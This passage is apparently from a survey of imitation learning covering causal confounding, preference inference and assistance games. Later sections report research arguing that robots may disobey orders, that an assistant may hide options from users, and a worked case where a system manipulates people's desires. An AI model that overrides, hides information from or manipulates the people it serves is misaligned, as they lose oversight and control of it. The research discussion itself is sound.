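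Another of the paper's experiments is clearer evidence for covariate shift. Park and Levine trained four clones on inputs with identical information and changed only the scale of the numbers, for example by multiplying the coordinates by 10. The clones had almost the same training and validation errors but very different success rates. Hidden information can't explain the difference, because all four had the same information. The error between each clone's actions and the expert's, measured in states the clone itself had reached, tracked success better than the validation error did.

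More data did not reliably help either. On two tasks with fixed datasets, clones trained on 10,000 episodes did slightly better than clones trained on 50,000 or 30,000, and the same was true of models four times larger. Codevilla and colleagues had attributed their similar result to uneven data, but here the smaller and larger datasets came from the same distribution. The cause is unknown, though Park and Levine suggest that a clone that memorises its recordings may drift less from them when it acts.

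### Which remedies should work

Each diagnosis predicts a different response to the usual remedies:

| Problem | More recordings | Expert's answers during practice | Fewer inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift, expert's policy easy to fit | Work | Work, but unnecessary | Unnecessary |
| Covariate shift, imperfect fit | Help until the fit stops improving | Work | May help, by removing a shortcut |
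| Expert-only variable, with a π-backdoor set | No help | Help only if history reveals the variable | Work, if the learner keeps the right ones |
| Expert-only variable, no π-backdoor set | No help | Help only if history reveals the variable | No help |

The expert's answers don't help in the exclusive-or drone example. A driver who answers questions during practice still looks at the tail light, so whatever traffic the drone sees, the driver says to brake half the time. The learner again ends up choosing at random. In the last row, the engineer needs something else, such as another sensor, knowledge about the reward or an expert who stays available.

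The table is less tidy in practice, because a clone can have both problems. The mazes of Tagor and colleagues show how they combine.

### The compass and the wind

In the first maze, wind disturbs the ant's compass. The ant has eight joint motors and 1,000 steps to reach the goal. The second maze has a humanoid robot with 21 motors and 2,000 steps. Ground tremors replace the wind, and a vibration sensor replaces the compass. Both mazes come in medium and large sizes.

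The causal learners ignore the misleading sensor. Tagor and colleagues choose their inputs with the sequential π-backdoor criterion, which takes 4.1 hours to apply exactly to a task of 2,000 steps. Their windowed adjustment takes seconds:

1. Draw the causal diagram for only k + 1 steps.
2. Use FINDOX to find the inputs for each action in this short diagram. If it can't cover every action, report that imitation is impossible.
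3. Describe each input by its age, such as the position two steps ago, and use the same list throughout the full task.

The proof that this gives valid inputs relies on the two earlier assumptions, that the causal structure doesn't change and that hidden influences have limited reach. To check the reach, we take the set of variables at step t, everything connected to them through chains of hidden common causes, and the direct causes of all of these. Nothing in this set may be more than k steps old.

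It isn't enough that each single arrow is short. In the paper's own counterexample, every arrow spans at most one step, but a window of one step leaves this path open:

X_T ↔ X_{T−1} ← X_{T−2} → O_{T−1} ↔ O_T ↔ Y

Here T is the last step, and the O's are observations. The window contains the colliders X_{T−1}, O_{T−1} and O_T, which open the path, and leaves out X_{T−2}, which would block it. According to the paper, a two-step window solves the problem, but this appears to be wrong. If hidden causes link every pair of neighbouring steps, as in this example, a similar path runs through X_{T−3}, and no fixed window is long enough. A wind that changes gradually can create such links, so the second assumption is stronger than it looks.

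Correct inputs don't prevent compounding errors, and Causal SQIL and Causal IQ-Learn address these through practice. Both learn a function Q(z, x), the long-term value of action x given the chosen inputs z. In Causal SQIL, each value moves towards

r + γ · (estimated value of the next situation)

where r is the fixed reward of 1 or 0 and γ is slightly below 1. A situation from which the learner can get back to the expert's route therefore becomes valuable, even though the learner's own steps earn nothing. The implied reward in Causal IQ-Learn is Q(z, x) − γV(z′), where V(z′) is the value of the next situation, and training adjusts Q so that this reward is high for the expert's behaviour.

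The success rates, in per cent, were:

| Method | Ant, medium | Ant, large | Humanoid, medium | Humanoid, large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 87.6 | 55.9 | 33.8 | 7.0 |
| Causal IQ-Learn | 84.3 | 58.9 | 19.1 | 3.0 |
| Causal SQIL | 90.7 | 45.0 | 24.7 | 8.0 |
| Causal cloning | 77.9 | 39.8 | 10.4 | 8.0 |
| Causal GAIL | 74.1 | 7.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| IQ-Learn | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.4 | 0.0 |
| SQIL | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
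| Cloning | 0.0 | 0.0 | 5.4 | 5.0 |
| GAIL | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The large ant maze shows both problems. All the methods that used the compass failed, including those that practised in the maze. Among the methods that ignored it, Causal IQ-Learn had a success rate 19 percentage points higher than causal cloning with the same inputs. The causal clone followed the expert's route at first and then drifted off it, as Spencer and colleagues would expect. Practice alone isn't sufficient, since Causal GAIL also practises but rarely completed the large maze, and so learned little about the later part.

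### Alike until the wind changes

During training, when the wind had the same distribution as in the recordings, GAIL, SQIL and IQ-Learn earned about as much with the compass as without it, and sometimes more. The gap in the table appeared only when the researchers changed the wind. Tagor and colleagues conclude that confounding can't be diagnosed during training.

They explain this with a one-step example that they solve exactly. A goal lies to the left or right of a junction. An exposed route to it succeeds only in calm weather, and a sheltered route succeeds 75% of the time in any weather. During the recordings the wind blows a quarter of the time, so both routes are equally good and the expert takes whichever one it is facing. This is the sheltered route two thirds of the time. The learner knows where the goal is but not which way the expert is facing. Its compass shows this correctly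 in calm weather and gives the opposite reading in wind. The success rates are:

| Policy | Wind 25% of the time | Wind 75% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | 0.750 | 0.583 |
| Clone without the compass | 0.750 | 0.583 |
| Clone with the compass | 0.721 | 0.517 |
| Always follows the compass | 0.688 | 0.396 |

The clone with the compass takes the exposed route in 30% of calm cases and 45% of windy ones, while the expert takes it a third of the time in both. This difference lowers the clone's performance by 0.029 in the original wind, which an engineer could easily mistake for noise.

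The one-step task has no compounding errors, and the recordings cover every combination of goal and compass reading. The failure also differs from covariate shift in the strict sense, where some inputs become more common but the right answer for each stays the same. When the compass points to the exposed route, the expert takes that route 60% of the time in the original wind but would take it only 14% of the time in the stronger one. Tagor and colleagues prove that a learner can't correct this by giving some recorded situations more weight, because reweighting doesn't change the most likely action for each compass reading. This rules out the kind of reweighting ALICE uses.

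However, a test under training conditions can sometimes reveal confounding. In the drone example and in Zhang and colleagues' binary highway model, clones did much worse than the expert even though conditions hadn't changed. Whether such a test exposes the problem depends on how strongly the hidden variable affects the reward, and in the mazes this effect was evidently weak.

### What the maze experiments leave open

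The evaluation changes the wind, so the compass gives different readings from those in training. This would mislead any learner that relied on the compass, whether or not the wind also affected the reward. The researchers varied how far the wind turns the compass from the true heading. In the medium ant maze, ordinary IQ-Learn succeeded 80.7% of the time at 15% of the full strength, close to the causal version's 82.5%, but never succeeded at 50%. In the large maze, it succeeded only 21.2% of the time at 15%, compared with 46.8% for the causal version. These results measure how much performance drops when a learner trusts a sensor that has become unreliable. Isolating the effect of confounding would also require a maze where the compass fails in the same way but the wind has no effect on the goal.

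The exact condition for imitation doesn't hold in the ant maze, as the paper acknowledges, because the hidden orientation affects both the expert's movements and where the ant ends up, so Theorem 1 doesn't guarantee that the learner will match the expert. The success rates are evidence that leaving out the compass helps when the researchers supply a diagram that identifies it as misleading. They did not compare their methods with DAgger or with a learner trained on recordings from several winds, either of which might have learned to rely less on the compass without the diagram.

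The results from the large humanoid maze reveal little about either problem. Causal cloning succeeded in 8.0 ± 2.7% of attempts and plain cloning in 5.0 ± 2.2%, so the difference is smaller than its standard error of about 3.5 points. Each rate comes from only 100 attempts, compared with 1,000 in the other mazes, and even the expert reached the goal in only 7% of attempts. The stated errors also match those expected from the number of attempts alone, so they seem to leave out differences between the three training runs of each method. Codevilla and colleagues found such differences to be large for driving clones.

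### Telling the two problems apart before deployment

Low error on held-out recordings is consistent with both diagnoses, so a useful test has to put the learner in control, restore the missing information, or change the conditions.

Spencer and colleagues recommend measuring how often the learner disagrees with the expert in the states the learner reaches. The engineer can compare this rate with the learner's error rate on held-out recordings. If the learner errs on 1% of the recordings but disagrees with the expert half the time when it drives, its errors have led it into states unlike those in the recordings. If the two rates are the same but the learner still scores worse than the expert, hidden information is the likelier cause. In the drone example, both rates are 50%.

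The comparison has two weaknesses. An expert with several equally good options will disagree with a competent learner, a problem Park and Levine also note in their own measure. A learner with a memory can also disagree with the expert more when the learner is the one acting, because of a hidden context. The clone in the two-box example does this when it treats its own guess as the expert's. Wen and colleagues' measure of how predictable the actions are can't distinguish these cases either, because both kinds of learner repeat themselves.

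Restoring the missing information is a more decisive test. An engineer with a simulator can train one clone on the usual inputs and another on everything the expert saw, then train both again with DAgger. If the failure is pure covariate shift, the extra inputs make little difference and DAgger removes the failure. In the drone example, adding the tail light raises the clone's score from 0.5 to 1, while DAgger leaves it at 0.5. Outside a simulator, the engineer could fit the missing sensor to a few cars. However, someone first has to suspect which information is missing, and an added input can create a new shortcut, like the brake indicator on the dashboard.

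If the engineer can score the outcome, the expert could begin the task and the learner could take over for only the last few steps. The learner then has no time to drift, so a drop in score even with very short takeovers suggests hidden information. A drop that appears only with longer takeovers, and grows faster than their length, suggests compounding errors. It is best for the learner to keep control until the end, because if the expert resumed control, the expert's later actions might no longer fit what the learner had done, as in the example of the driver's mood.

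None of these tests would have reliably detected the problem with the compass, because using it did so little harm in the original wind. To detect it reliably, the engineer needs recordings of the expert under different conditions, but no scores. In the route example, the expert takes the sheltered route two thirds of the time in any wind. But when the compass reading is the same, the expert's choices change with the weather, which shows that the compass is unsafe to copy from. As with the method of Bica and colleagues, this comparison helps only if conditions differ between the recordings. A change in the expert's choices can also mean that a variable the learner needs is missing.

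An engineer who has only recordings from one set of conditions and no way to score the learner can't rule out hidden information, as the drone example shows.

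## When should the learner depart from the expert?

Suppose a driver slows down on the same bridge every day, and the learner sees no reason to do so. There are at least three possible explanations:

| Explanation | Example | What the learner should do on the bridge |
|---|---|---|
| The driver knows something the learner doesn't | Children often cross just beyond the bridge, out of the camera's view | Slow down |
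| The driver is mistaken | The driver wrongly believes that the bridge is icy | Keep its speed |
| The driver wants something else | The driver likes the view | Slow down for this driver, but not for everyone |

The recordings are the same in all three cases, so a clone slows down whichever explanation is right. Improving on the driver requires knowing which one is right, and without a recorded reward, the driver's behaviour is the only evidence.

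### Why error and preference look the same

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) models a person as a reward function R and a planner p, which is a rule that turns a reward function into a policy. The planner contains all of the person's skill, biases and mistakes. The learner observes the policy π = p(R) and tries to recover R.

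Their Theorem 1 says that for every policy and every reward function, some planner turns that reward into that policy. The proof takes one line, because a planner can ignore the reward and always return π. The driver's behaviour on the bridge therefore fits any reward at all, including these:

- The driver wants nothing and would act this way regardless.
- The driver wants to do exactly what they do at each moment, and succeeds perfectly.
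- The driver wants to avoid doing exactly that, and fails perfectly.

More data cannot help, because the theorem already assumes the learner knows what the person would do in every state. This problem is worse than the usual ambiguity in IRL, because a learner could resolve much of that ambiguity by watching an optimal expert in enough different environments.

Not knowing the reward can lead to severe losses. Suppose a learner chooses between two actions with rewards between −1 and 1, and doesn't know which is better. The worst possible loss is 2, when it picks an action worth −1 and the other is worth 1. Tossing a coin reduces the worst expected loss to 1, and no other policy does better. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a general result of this kind by Everitt and co-authors, that for any policy, some reward function makes the learner's loss at least half of the worst possible.

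Choosing the simplest explanation probably doesn't favor a realistic one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that describes the planner and the reward together. The three strange explanations above are about as short as any explanation can be, because each requires little more than a description of the policy itself. A realistic explanation is probably longer, because it has to specify how strongly each bias affects each decision. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it is longer but don't prove it, and their whole argument assumes a programming language in which operations such as reversing a sign are short.

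Simplicity also can't distinguish a reward from its opposite. If p is a planner, define −p as the planner that does what p would do for the opposite reward. Then

(−p)(−R) = p(R)

so a competent person who wants R and a perfectly incompetent person who wants −R behave identically. The two descriptions have nearly the same length.

### What extra assumptions can do

Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate the problem with a poker game in which Alice decides whether to call Bob's bet. She has a full house, which loses only if Bob holds one particular pair of cards. That is unlikely, but he has been playing very confidently. If Alice calls, her choice is consistent with two exactly opposite rewards. She may want to win money and expect to win because of the probabilities, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and expect to lose because of his confidence.

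We could watch Alice in other situations. If she folded a hand that she knew would win, most people would conclude that she wanted Bob to have the money, but Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this inference already assumes she acts sensibly on what she knows. We could also look at how she decides. If she runs a program that estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls when it is above one half, she seems to want money. If the program estimates that chance from Bob's behaviour and calls when it is below one half, she seems to want him to win. But this works only if we know what the variables in the program stand for, and for a human brain we mostly don't. Penalising explanations that take longer to compute doesn't rule out the strange ones either.

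People nevertheless often agree when they judge each other's goals. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and how they are likely to fail. They call these assumptions normative because observation alone cannot supply them. They hope that a few would be enough to infer the rest from data.

If we assume only that the expert does better than someone acting at random, we can rule out that the expert wants the opposite of what they seem to want, because they would do worse than random under the reversed reward. Zhang and colleagues make a similar assumption, that the expert's performance is satisfactory. But the learner can't use this assumption to decide when to depart from the expert, because the driver who wants to do exactly what they do at each moment also satisfies it, and the best way to serve that driver is to copy them.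 To justify a departure, the learner needs an assumption about what kinds of mistakes the expert makes.

### When ignorance looks like preference

One common kind of mistake comes from a false belief. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, infer a person's beliefs and preferences together. Their model assumes that a person picks action a with probability proportional to

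exp( α · EU(a) )

where α controls how consistently the person picks the best option. EU(a) is the expected value of the action according to the person's own beliefs, which may be wrong. Given some observed choices, the model computes how probable each combination of beliefs, preferences and biases is.

In one test scene, a person walks to a donut shop although another branch of the same chain is closer. The person may prefer the more distant branch or may not know that the closer one is open. Suppose that 20% of people prefer the distant branch, that 30% don't know about the closer one, and that the two are unrelated. Then 44% of people go to the distant branch, and only about 45% of those (0.20/0.44) prefer it. A learner that assumes everyone knows about both branches would be certain of the preference. Watching the same person make the trip a hundred times would not correct this overconfidence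 if the person never found out about the closer branch.

In another scene, a person takes a long route past a closed noodle shop and eats at a vegetarian café. If the person believed the noodle shop was open, the model infers that they probably wanted noodles, even though they never ate any. Evans and colleagues asked 31 people to explain the first scene and 40 to explain the second. People's three most common kinds of explanation were also the three that the model rated highest. In both rankings, explanations based on false beliefs and preferences came above those based on temptation.

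In another experiment, which concerned temptation rather than ignorance, a person chose donuts twice and the vegetarian café once. The model gave a probability of 0.59 that they preferred the café. Of 50 human judges, 54% agreed, which is too close to half to be strong support. Comparing the model with people also shows only whether its inferences match theirs, not whether either are correct.

In a causal diagram, a false belief affects the reward only through the expert's action, so it doesn't prevent a clone from matching the expert. To do better, the learner has to find out that the belief is false, which it can often do by giving the expert the missing information. If the expert still walks to the distant branch after hearing about the closer one, it is much more likely that they prefer the distant one.

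Experts may also improve while the learner watches. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi et al., 2026) studies a demonstrator who makes mistakes at first and gets better with practice. It proves that some methods can recover the reward under particular assumptions about how the demonstrator improves, and that in other cases no method can guarantee this.

### Obeying orders or inferring preferences

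If an expert's mistakes are random, a learner can average them out. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, compare a robot that always follows orders with one that uses the orders to infer what the person wants. A list of features φ(a) describes each available action a, and its reward is θ · φ(a). The person knows the weights θ but the robot doesn't. At each step, the person orders action a with probability proportional to

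exp( θ · φ(a) / β )

A person with β near 0 almost always orders the best action, while one with a very large β orders at random. The robot estimates θ from all the orders so far, including the current one, and takes the best action for that estimate. Milli and colleagues define its autonomy advantage as

Δ = E[ reward of the robot's action − reward of the ordered action ]

For example, a person tells a car each morning to take the motorway or the back road. The preferred road is worth 1 and the other is worth −1, and before the first order the car considers either preference equally likely. If β = 2, the person orders the preferred road 73% of the time. A car that infers the preference takes whichever road the person has ordered more often:

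| Orders received | Obedient car takes the preferred road | Inferring car takes the preferred road |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 73% |
| 3 | 73% | 82% |
| 11 | 73% | 95% |

On the third morning, the inferring car disobeys 20% of the time. Its average reward that day is 0.64, compared with 0.46 for the obedient car, so Δ is 0.18.

Milli and colleagues prove that if the robot's model is correct and each situation is independent of the last, a robot that infers what the person wants as well as possible never does worse on average than an obedient one. Obedience is optimal only if the person never makes a mistake. The more mistakes a person makes, the more the robot gains from disobeying them in the long run, but the longer it takes to learn what they want. If its estimate of what they want converges to the truth, the robot eventually follows only the optimal orders.

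They recommend using the maximum likelihood estimate, which is the θ that makes the orders most probable. If the size of θ is limited, a robot that uses this estimate obeys the first order whenever that order would be the best choice under some preference. It also takes the same actions if it is wrong about β, whereas the theoretically optimal robot may not.

### How a missing feature reverses the result

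Now suppose the person prefers the motorway on dry days and the back road on wet days, 40% of days are wet, and the car doesn't take the weather into account. The person orders the motorway 55% of the time, so the car eventually concludes that they prefer it and always takes it. It is then right on 60% of days, while the obedient car is right on 73%. The autonomy advantage has fallen to 0.20 − 0.46 = −0.26. In this example, the person gives the wrong order 27% of the time, so the inferring car does worse in the long run whenever more than 27% of days are wet, up to the point where it would start to favour the back road.

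Milli and colleagues found the same reversal in simulations with 10 actions, 10 features and β = 2. A robot missing features disobeyed too often and could do worse than an obedient one. A robot with extra, irrelevant features was more obedient than it needed to be but still gained from its independence. In the road example, a car that kept separate counts for wet and dry days would learn more slowly if the weather didn't matter, but it would eventually be right every day. Milli and colleagues therefore advise engineers to include too many features rather than too few.

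They also propose a test for missing features. The robot obeys its first ten orders and checks, for each one, whether it would have obeyed if that had been its only order. If it would often have refused, no preference it can represent explains the orders, so it stays obedient. In their simulations, this helped when features were missing and did no harm otherwise. The test would not help the car, because with only two roads, either order makes sense on its own.

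A variable that only the expert sees has much the same effect as a missing feature. In the exclusive-or drone example, the driver's braking looks random to a learner that can't see the tail light. A learner that treats unexplained behaviour as error would average out the braking and lose everything that makes the driver good.

Systematic errors cause a different problem. The physician in the earlier hospital example always picks the worse treatment. If a robot could see everything she reacts to and assumed her errors were random, it would conclude that she wants her patients to do badly. The counterfactual agent avoids this conclusion because it observes the patients' outcomes.

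Armstrong and Mindermann point out a darker side to the argument for disobedience, since a robot that best serves an irrational person's preferences might take control away from them. It might also change what they want. Suppose leaving people alone is worth 10 by their real preferences, and a system can instead manipulate them into wanting something that is easy to provide. The manipulation lowers the value by their real preferences to 9, but is worth 1,000 if the new desires count as their real preferences. If the system considers this 1% likely, manipulation has an expected value of

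0.01 · 1,000 + 0.99 · 9 = 18.9

and the system chooses it. The danger comes from letting the system influence the behaviour that it uses as evidence about preferences.

### When the learner sees more than the person

In the cases so far, the expert has usually seen at least as much as the learner. But a robot may have better sensors than its operator, and an AI assistant may read files that its user never opens. If the learner then follows the person's choice, it acts on less information than is available. Researchers study this problem with assistance games, in which a person and an assistant share a reward function that only the person knows.

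*Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld et al., 2024) asks whether a perfectly helpful assistant would ever hide information from the person it is helping. It defines an action as interfering with the person's observations if another action would have the same effects and immediate reward but give the person more information.

In the simplest example from Emmons and colleagues, an assistant installs some software, and the installation works half the time. The user then decides whether to run an experiment, which is worth 1 if the installation worked and −2 if it didn't. Not running it is worth 0. Without an error log, the user doesn't run the experiment, because it is worth −0.5 on average. With the log, the user runs it only when the installation worked, which is worth 0.5 on average. The best assistant therefore turns the log on, even though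 this reveals its failures. By contrast, training on human ratings can reward a system for hiding error messages, according to a result by Lang and co-authors that Emmons and colleagues cite.

The answer changes if the assistant knows something the user doesn't. Suppose the user sees a list of available versions of a program, and only the assistant knows which ones are compatible with the user's other software. If it cannot send messages, its best policy is to remove the incompatible versions from the list. The results of Emmons and colleagues depend on what each side knows and how they can communicate:

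| Situation | Must the best assistant hide information? |
|---|---|
| The assistant sees nothing that the person doesn't | No, if the person responds optimally |
| The assistant sees more and can't send messages | Sometimes |
| The assistant sees more and can send unlimited messages | No, if the person responds optimally |
| The person's ordinary choices don't reveal their preferences, and they won't choose differently to signal them | Sometimes, to find out what they prefer |
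| The person makes more mistakes when the options are close in value | Sometimes, even if neither side has private information |

In the last row's example, a user chooses between two options, one worth 0 and the other worth either 1 or 7. A full manual shows the exact values, while a short summary shows only which option is better. For one level of randomness in the user's choices, the user earns 3.93 on average with the summary and 3.86 with the manual, because a user with the manual makes more mistakes when the better option is worth only 1.

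Emmons and colleagues also simulated a choice among five products, each with one quality that the user sees and another that the assistant may see. When the assistant had no private information, hiding products only lowered the reward. The more private information it had, the more hiding some products helped, although hiding too many also removed useful information. The simulated users considered only what they saw and inferred nothing from a missing product.

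These results do not justify hiding information in general, because they assume that the assistant has exactly the user's goals, which an engineer cannot confirm from behaviour alone. A user who sees a shortened list cannot tell whether the assistant left out versions because they were incompatible or because it has the wrong goal. Explaining the problem lets the user check, so it is usually better when there is time. But Emmons and colleagues note that messages take effort to read and that people may misunderstand them.

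### A warning has to change the decision

Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, shows that a warning can be useless if the person doesn't treat it as evidence. A warehouse robot plans to fetch an item from a high shelf. Its sensors show that a bracket is about to give way, but the operator on the floor can't see this. Her expected reward for the plan is 430 if the shelf is sound and −840 if it isn't. She considers a bad shelf 30% likely, so for her the plan is worth

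0.7 · 430 + 0.3 · (−840) = 49

The robot can carry out the plan or, at a cost of 100, ask the operator to review it. If she doesn't treat the request as a sign of danger, she still expects a gain of 49 from the plan, so she approves it. The robot can predict this, so it carries out the plan without asking, with an expected loss of 840. She would stop the plan only if she already considered a bad shelf more than 34% likely.

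If the robot and the operator both know that the robot asks only when the shelf is unsafe, she stops the plan as soon as it asks. The robot doesn't know her preferences, and some operators in the model would not object to the plan even if the shelf is unsafe. Asking is still worthwhile if the probability that she would object is above 100/840, or about 12%. If that probability is 50%, this agreement gains 96 on average over never asking.

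Repeated experience can also solve the problem, but only after an accident. With a bad bracket, the robot drops the item or topples the stack 90% of the time, so the operator would probably learn of the danger from the first accident. The model restricts the robot to acting or asking. A robot that could cancel its own plan would avoid this accident, but it would have to judge for itself whether the operator would object.

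Agreeing on what signals mean may be hard in larger problems. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) gives efficient methods for a person and an assistant to learn to cooperate over repeated interactions. The methods guarantee about 63% of the best possible value, and no efficient method can guarantee more unless a widely held conjecture in computer science is false.

### When a departure is justified

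Whether to depart depends on how likely the expert is to be wrong and on what each kind of error would cost. Let p be the probability that the learner's choice is better than the expert's, G the gain if it is, and L the loss if it isn't. Departing is worthwhile on average if

p · G > (1 − p) · L, or p > L / (G + L)

Suppose a driver brakes on a road that looks clear to the learner. Driving on would gain 1 unit of reward if the driver is mistaken but lose 100 if there is a hazard, so the learner should override the driver only if it is more than 99% sure the road is clear. If instead the learner sees what looks like a hazard and the driver doesn't brake, braking risks only 1 unit and could save 100, so the learner should brake if the probability of a hazard is above 1%. This calculation requires some knowledge of the reward, but an engineer may be able to judge that a collision is far worse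 than a short delay without knowing the driver's other preferences.

The recordings alone do not determine p. The following conditions make a departure easier or harder to justify:

| Question | Favours deferring | Favours departing |
|---|---|---|
| Who sees more? | The expert may be reacting to something hidden from the learner | The learner sees everything relevant that the expert sees, or more |
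| Does anyone observe the reward? | No | Yes, both when the learner follows the expert and when it doesn't |
| How well is the reward's form known? | Important features may be missing | The features are complete, or it is clear which outcomes are better |
| What would an error cost? | Overriding the expert could cause serious or permanent harm | The departure is cautious or easy to reverse |

Meeting one of these conditions can make up for not meeting another. Observed rewards can justify overriding an expert who sees more, as in the hospital example. Without observed rewards, knowing the reward's form can be enough, as when causal IRL outperforms the expert. A learner that has neither, and sees less than the expert, has no sound basis for treating a disagreement as the expert's mistake.

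Deferring to an expert is different from imitating one, as the drone example shows. Deference is easiest to justify when the expert is present and can still act on what they see. Once the expert has left, the learner can only reproduce their past decisions, and its engineer has to ask whether the available inputs are good enough to do so.

A learner has the strongest case for departing from the expert when the expert often makes mistakes and the learner can measure the results. If it always defers under those conditions, it repeats errors that it could have prevented. Milli and colleagues expect that robots should eventually decide for themselves which orders to follow, but they want current robots to err on the side of obedience because the robots' models of people are likely to be wrong.

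An engineer can often reduce the uncertainty before choosing between the two. The learner could ask the driver on the bridge why they slowed down. If the driver mentions ice, the learner can check the road and tell the driver what it finds. If the driver mentions children beyond the bridge, the engineer knows which sensor is missing.
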